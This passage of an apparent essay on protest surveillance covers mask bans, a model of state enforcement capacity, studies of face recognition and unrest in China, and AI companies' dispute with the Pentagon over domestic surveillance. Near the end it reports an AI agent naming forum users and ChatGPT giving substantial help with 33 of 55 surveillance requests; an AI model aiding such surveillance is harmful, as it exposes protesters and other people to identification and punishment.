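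Most of the people scanned were probably suspected immigrants rather than protesters, but officers can use the same phones to scan anyone who films or follows them. Techdirt describes a stop in which at least four masked officers photographed an activist who had been warning people about raids. The recording does not show whether they were using the app. The number of scans also does not show how many protesters officers identified or what happened to those protesters afterwards.

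The officers' own masks caused a separate dispute. The Department of Homeland Security says that agents cover their faces because activists publish their names and threaten their families. Opponents reply that people can't complain about an officer they can't identify, and that criminals can pose as masked agents. When all of an agency's officers wear masks and similar vests, individual officers are hard to identify, just as protesters are in a crowd dressed in black.

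Visible badge numbers could resolve much of this conflict. They let a court or an inspector identify the officer without giving passers-by a name to search for online. They work only if the agency keeps accurate records and discloses them when someone complains, and critics don't trust agencies to do this.

California banned most law enforcement officers, including federal ones, from wearing masks on duty starting in January 2026, and separately required them to display identification. The federal government sued. In February a federal judge blocked the mask ban for federal agents because it exempted California's state police and so discriminated against the federal government, but she let the identification rule stand at that stage. That month, Democrats in Congress made ending the use of masks one of their conditions for funding the department.

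Activists have tried to identify masked agents with AI. Dominick Skinner, who runs one such project from the Netherlands, told Politico in 2025 that volunteers had named at least 20 agents using software that fills in the hidden part of a face. But the software can only generate a plausible mouth and chin. After a federal agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis in January 2026, people circulated AI-generated pictures of him without his mask, and internet users accused men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

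### The argument over mask bans

American mask bans are much older than face recognition. New York passed one in 1845 after tenant farmers disguised themselves in masks and calico gowns to resist rent collectors, and several southern states passed theirs in the twentieth century against the Ku Klux Klan. New York repealed its law in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2024 Nassau County, on Long Island, made hiding one's face in public punishable by up to a year in jail, with exceptions for health and religion. France has punished face-covering at disorderly demonstrations with up to a year in prison since 2019.

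Police and other supporters of mask bans argue that masks embolden people to commit crimes and prevent officers from finding them afterwards. A few people can smash windows and then disappear among thousands of peaceful marchers in masks, who provide cover whether they want to or not. Supporters in Nassau County also argued that masked groups frighten people, particularly Jewish residents after the protests over the war in Gaza. In 2020, Hong Kong's top court accepted similar reasoning about violence.

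Rights groups reply that many innocent people have good reasons to hide their faces from cameras. A picture taken at Pride may reveal someone's sexual orientation, and an immigrant or a government employee may have more to lose from being identified than from a fine. People with weak immune systems need masks too, and a health exception leaves police officers to judge who is ill. The Hungarian groups object that their country's ban applies regardless of why people cover their faces, even if they identify themselves when police ask.

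The police argument for mask bans is strongest where violence has already begun, and a narrower law can meet much of it. In 2024 North Carolina increased the penalties for people who wear a mask to hide their identity while committing another crime. A law like that doesn't affect peaceful marchers, but if they stay masked, officers will still have trouble identifying someone who breaks a window. A general ban helps officers more, but only if people obey it or the police are willing to arrest peaceful people for wearing masks. It also exposes everyone at the march to face recognition. The case for a general ban is therefore weaker where police may search every face in the footage than where searches are limited to serious crimes.

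### Which cases become known

These cases are a poor sample of protests in general. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court*, a 2024 study of how prosecutors use surveillance evidence, relied on judgments, court records and interviews with activists, lawyers and campaign groups. Those sources suit a study of trials, but protesters who wore masks and never heard from the police don't appear in court files.

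Suppose that 10,000 masked people and 10,000 unmasked people join a march, and prosecutors later charge 20 of the masked marchers and 100 of the unmasked ones. The masked marchers' risk of being charged was 80 per cent lower. But a journalist who reads the court files will find the 20 people whose masks failed but nobody whose mask worked. Without knowing how many marchers wore masks and how many didn't, the journalist can't calculate either group's risk.

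The Chinese protester with the balaclava is known because the police found him. Others may have left their phones at home and escaped notice, and they have good reason not to tell a newspaper how they did it. Court files and interviews therefore tend to make obfuscation look less effective than it is.

Stories about very large crowds probably mislead in the other direction. Journalists from many countries covered Budapest Pride in 2025, where more than 200,000 people defied a ban and the police fined none of them. ILGA-Europe reports that in March 2026 the same police force banned a silent, stationary demonstration by a small group for transgender and non-binary people. Few people outside Hungary heard about that ban, and nobody can count the protests that organisers abandoned before asking for permission.

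## What this means for the power of states over citizens

Hungarian police could probably have identified many of the Budapest Pride marchers, but they fined none of them. Identification and punishment are separate risks, and a simple model with invented numbers illustrates how they combine.

### A model of enforcement capacity

Suppose that N people break a rule, the state can identify a share q of them, and it has the capacity to punish C people. It can't punish more people than it has identified, or more than its capacity allows, so the average rule-breaker's risk of punishment is

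risk = min(q, C/N)

If a million people break a rule and the state can punish 5,000 of them, C/N is 0.5 per cent. If the state identifies 20 per cent of the rule-breakers, it has 200,000 names and can punish one in 40. If people hide well enough to halve the share identified, the state has 100,000 names and still punishes 5,000 people. The table compares this case with one in which the state can punish 500,000.

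| Share identified | Punished if capacity is 5,000 | Punished if capacity is 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At the lower capacity, hiding doesn't reduce the number of people punished until the state can identify fewer than one in 200. At the higher capacity, cutting the share identified from 20 to 10 per cent spares 100,000 people punishment. No country could suddenly imprison 500,000 people, but software that issues fines, cancels licences or freezes bank accounts could penalize that many.

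Hiding can still help an individual when the state can punish few people, but it passes the risk to others. Suppose half of the million wear masks, and the state can identify 5 per cent of them and 35 per cent of the rest. If it can punish only 5,000 people and picks them at random from those it has identified, it will punish 625 masked people and 4,375 unmasked. If it could punish 500,000, it would punish everyone it identified, which is 25,000 masked people and 175,000 unmasked. The masks would have saved 150,000 people from punishment without adding to anyone else's risk.

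Higher capacity also removes safety in numbers. Identification limits each person's risk to 20 per cent, and the risk stays at that level until the crowd reaches C/q people. Beyond that size, capacity is the limit, and doubling the crowd halves everyone's risk. The threshold is 25,000 people at the lower capacity and 2.5 million at the higher one, so a million people could protect one another without hiding only at the lower capacity.

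The model assumes that identification takes no officer time, but the same officers may have to identify people and punish them. Suppose a force has 55,000 officer-hours, and each case takes one hour for identification and ten hours for everything else. The force can punish 5,000 people. If masks raise the identification time to 12 hours, it can punish only 2,500. Hiding then reduces the number punished even though the police could eventually identify more people than they have time to punish. Software that identifies people in minutes would remove this benefit of hiding.

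### Severity, chosen targets and collective liability

The model ignores how harsh the penalties are. A 0.5 per cent chance of ten years in prison and a 20 per cent chance of losing 90 days' pay both work out to an average loss of about 18 days, but few people would find them equally frightening. A state that can punish only a few people can still deter many by punishing those few severely.

The state can also choose whom to punish. Suppose that 2,000 of the million people are organisers, and that the state identifies and punishes 90 per cent of them. That accounts for 1,800 of the 5,000 people it can punish. An organiser's risk is then 90 per cent and everyone else's is about 0.3 per cent, although the average is still 0.5 per cent. Hiding would greatly reduce the organisers' risk, even if the average stayed the same.

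Hiding among others gives no protection against collective punishment, because a state that punishes everybody present doesn't need to know who did what. Hong Kong's courts moved in this direction when they accepted protest clothing as a sign of encouraging a riot. A government can also shut a cafe because of its customers or cut off a whole district's internet.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

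Nobody has measured all three of the model's quantities for a real protest movement, but two studies of local governments in China show what officials did with new surveillance technology.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with records of government contracts for face recognition. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

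Places with more unrest bought more face recognition, so simply comparing places that had it with places that didn't would not show whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead, because rain, thunder and other conditions affect whether people protest on a given day and officials can't control them. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from its weather, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more face recognition.

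An increase of one standard deviation in agencies' past purchases of face recognition weakened the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, and by about half when the agencies had also bought cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did face recognition bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error in the simplest version of the analysis that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Although officials couldn't control the weather, they chose how much to buy, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. The contracts also don't show whether people stayed home because they feared the cameras or because the police had already detained the organisers. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

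They also found that unrest helped the industry. Within two years of winning their first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, companies had released about 49 per cent more software. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Protests in one country may therefore help to improve the surveillance systems that other governments can buy.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examined an earlier system, the Golden Shield Project. Its first phase connected population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and its second added street cameras. Counties completed the project at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it. The first phase raised local spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4 to 12 per cent, depending on the statistical method.

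Political detentions nearly doubled in counties that tested the cameras, but from a very low base. The average county detained 0.13 activists a year, and the cameras added about 0.1. Across the roughly 660 test counties, that comes to about 60 more people a year. Almost any state could detain more people than that, so capacity probably wasn't what limited detentions. The police seem to have used better information to choose their targets.

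Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content if it can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints, but that once it can identify the committed ones, locking them up is cheaper. In counties that had completed the first phase, security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere and welfare spending by about 31 million yuan less. If Xu is right, obfuscation that hides committed opponents could push a government to spend more on everybody, including people who never protest.

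Xu's list of prisoners comes from human rights organisations and is incomplete, and the security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. By 2017 the test counties were detaining no more activists than the others. Xu suggests that the authorities there may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide from surveillance, but he can't tell which from his data.

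*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 respondents. Chen and Zhan treat acceptance of surveillance as a judgement about risks and benefits, which may change when people learn that the state wants to use surveillance for control. In a separate study, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, they argue that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules partly because they watch themselves and one another. They expect this effect to fade as people get used to the cameras and reconsider how likely punishment is. In the model above, the effect would fade if people realised that the state was identifying far more of them than it could punish.

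### Stopping protests before they start

A government may never have to punish a million people if it can keep them from organising. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model this as a contest between a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort r to put into preventive repression, such as monitoring and detaining potential organisers. The opposition chooses how much effort p to put into mobilising people. The chance that the government falls is

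[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

where S is the chance that the government stops the opposition from organising at all, and G is the chance that the opposition wins if it does organise. New technology makes both sides' efforts cheaper.

Dragu and Lupu prove that, in their model, better technology always leads the government to use more preventive repression, which makes the government more likely to stop the opposition early. Even technology that helps only the opposition has this effect, because the government expects more dissent and prepares for it. The effect on the government's survival is less certain, since an opposition that manages to organise may be stronger.

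Suppose that new technology raises S, the chance that the government stops a movement from organising, from 50 to 70 per cent. It also raises G, the chance that a movement which does organise brings the government down, from 20 to 30 per cent. The government's overall chance of falling drops from 10 to 9 per cent. But someone who studied only the movements that organised would see their success rate rise, and might conclude that the technology was helping them.

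Dragu and Lupu didn't analyse obfuscation, but their model suggests it could have two opposing effects. If masks make protest safer, the government has more reason to prevent protests, for instance by banning masks or detaining activists on their way to a march. If obfuscation makes prevention harder, perhaps because the police can't work out who runs a group chat, the government will do less to prevent protests and the opposition will become more active. The second effect clearly makes the government more likely to fall, but the first may not.

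The model has only one opposition group and one government, and Dragu and Lupu didn't test it against data. It also leaves out delays in learning to use new tools. In a later summary of their argument, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), they note that governments sometimes learn more slowly than activists but can then put huge resources into a tool. Activists may therefore benefit from a new tool for a while, even if the government gains more in the end.

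### Can AI replace analysts and informers?

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, together about one for every 60 people. AI could do much of their reading, watching and filing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, although it doesn't create authoritarian practices.

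By a rough calculation, the saving could be large. If an analyst needs three hours to go through one person's online history, covering a million people would take about 1,700 analysts working for a year. The AI agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on forum users cost $1 to $4 per attempt, so a million attempts would cost at most $4 million. But the agent named the wrong person about 7 per cent of the time, which would mean around 74,000 wrong names. A state would still need many staff to check the results unless it didn't care about punishing the wrong people.

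There is some evidence that police forces have already adjusted. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Xu found that spending on security rose after counties completed an earlier surveillance system. The two results are compatible, because better information can reduce the need for patrols while giving detectives and courts more cases.

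Language models can also help to build surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts linked to China whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. Hussain and Vincent also made 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT, which gave substantial help with 33. They chose the requests to explore what it would produce, so this isn't a general rate of compliance. A large state also has engineers who could do the same work.

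The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a move in Iran from manual review of footage to connected systems that match faces across time and place.

Informers are harder to replace than analysts, because they can report what people say in a room without phones or why a friend has suddenly become nervous. China has kept people involved in its surveillance. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. Iran's Nazer app also relies on people to report what they see.

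However, digital surveillance may provoke less opposition than informers do. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that both deter people from taking part in politics, but argued that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because it is less intrusive.

### AI companies and domestic surveillance

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei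 warned that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

According to Zeale (2026), a senior Pentagon official had argued hours before Amodei's statement that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal, so the department would never engage in it. The two sides seem to have meant different things by the term. Amodei was worried about the government combining data it can legally buy, and a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent that.

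Within hours of the government labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI (2026) listed a ban on mass domestic surveillance among its "red lines". The contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight rules. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the models run only in the cloud, where the company can check how the department uses them. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim to have prevented domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of it.

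In August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, in a separate case, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). One judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

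Protesters can't rely on limits that AI companies set on surveillance for long-term protection. A government that one company turns down can go to a competitor or run an openly available model on its own computers. A refusal may still delay the government or leave it with a less capable system, and citizens learn from the public argument what their government wants to do.

### Should people have to hide?

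Brunton and Nissenbaum defend obfuscation as a tool for people with little power. Someone who can't avoid the cameras, find out what the state knows or wait years for a court ruling can still make the records about them less reliable, without anyone's permission. This may give them time, which helps if circumstances are likely to change, as they did in Hungary, where a court ruling and a new government ended the case against Budapest's mayor. But delay can also help the state, which can keep its footage until it has better software or a more obedient court.

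Campaigners for legal limits argue that individuals shouldn't have to solve the problem of mass surveillance themselves. Belu and Kambo, in *Can a COVID-19 face mask protect you from facial recognition technology too?*, describe how activists tried to design a patterned mask for Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance. The activists couldn't find out which face-recognition systems the authorities used, so they couldn't tell whether the mask worked. They produced it anyway as a symbol, but concluded that governments must ban mass face recognition in public places.

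Such a ban would protect everybody, including well-known people and those who can't hide. In the model, it would reduce the share of people the state can identify, and protesters wouldn't have to do anything. But it works only if the police obey it and somebody can check that they do, and the governments people most need to hide from are the least likely to accept legal limits. Russian police didn't have to record their use of face recognition, and Hungary's parliament extended police powers in a single vote.

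Governments have a serious argument for being able to identify people in crowds. If 100 people in a march of 100,000 attack shops or bystanders, police who can identify those 100 can leave everyone else alone, instead of dispersing the whole march or arresting everyone nearby. Victims also have a right to see their attackers prosecuted, whatever cause the march supports. US prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and investigators identified many of them from video. People who want protesters to be anonymous may not want anonymity for that crowd.

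This argument assumes that the state will use identification only against people who commit serious offences. Georgia used cameras to fine people for standing in the road, and Hong Kong's courts convicted people of rioting without evidence that they had been violent. The argument is much stronger where an independent judge must approve each search and the police must delete everyone else's data.

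Some people think the loyalty of the security forces matters more than any of this, because a state's capacity to punish depends on what its officers are willing to do. In February 1979 Iran's army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy fell the same day. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces didn't shoot. In January 2026 Iran's forces fired on protesters. Dragu and Lupu include a version of this point, since leaders have to pay the people who carry out repression and are worse off when those people disobey.

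If the outcome of a protest depends on whether officers stay loyal to the government, protesters may sometimes do better to show their faces. An officer may be more reluctant to hurt people he recognises, and a government can more easily portray a masked crowd as dangerous. But protesters who show their faces will be easier to punish later if the officers stay loyal.

AI could make it harder for officials to check a government's power by refusing orders. Xu argues that digital surveillance makes dictators less dependent on soldiers and large organisations of human agents, which might turn against them. When a fine requires a police officer, a clerk and a judge, any of them can refuse or work slowly, but far fewer people could do so if software identified the offender and took the money from a bank account. Governments still need people to make arrests, guard prisoners and fire on crowds,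 so automation would most increase their power over citizens whom they can control with fines, lost jobs and blocked accounts.
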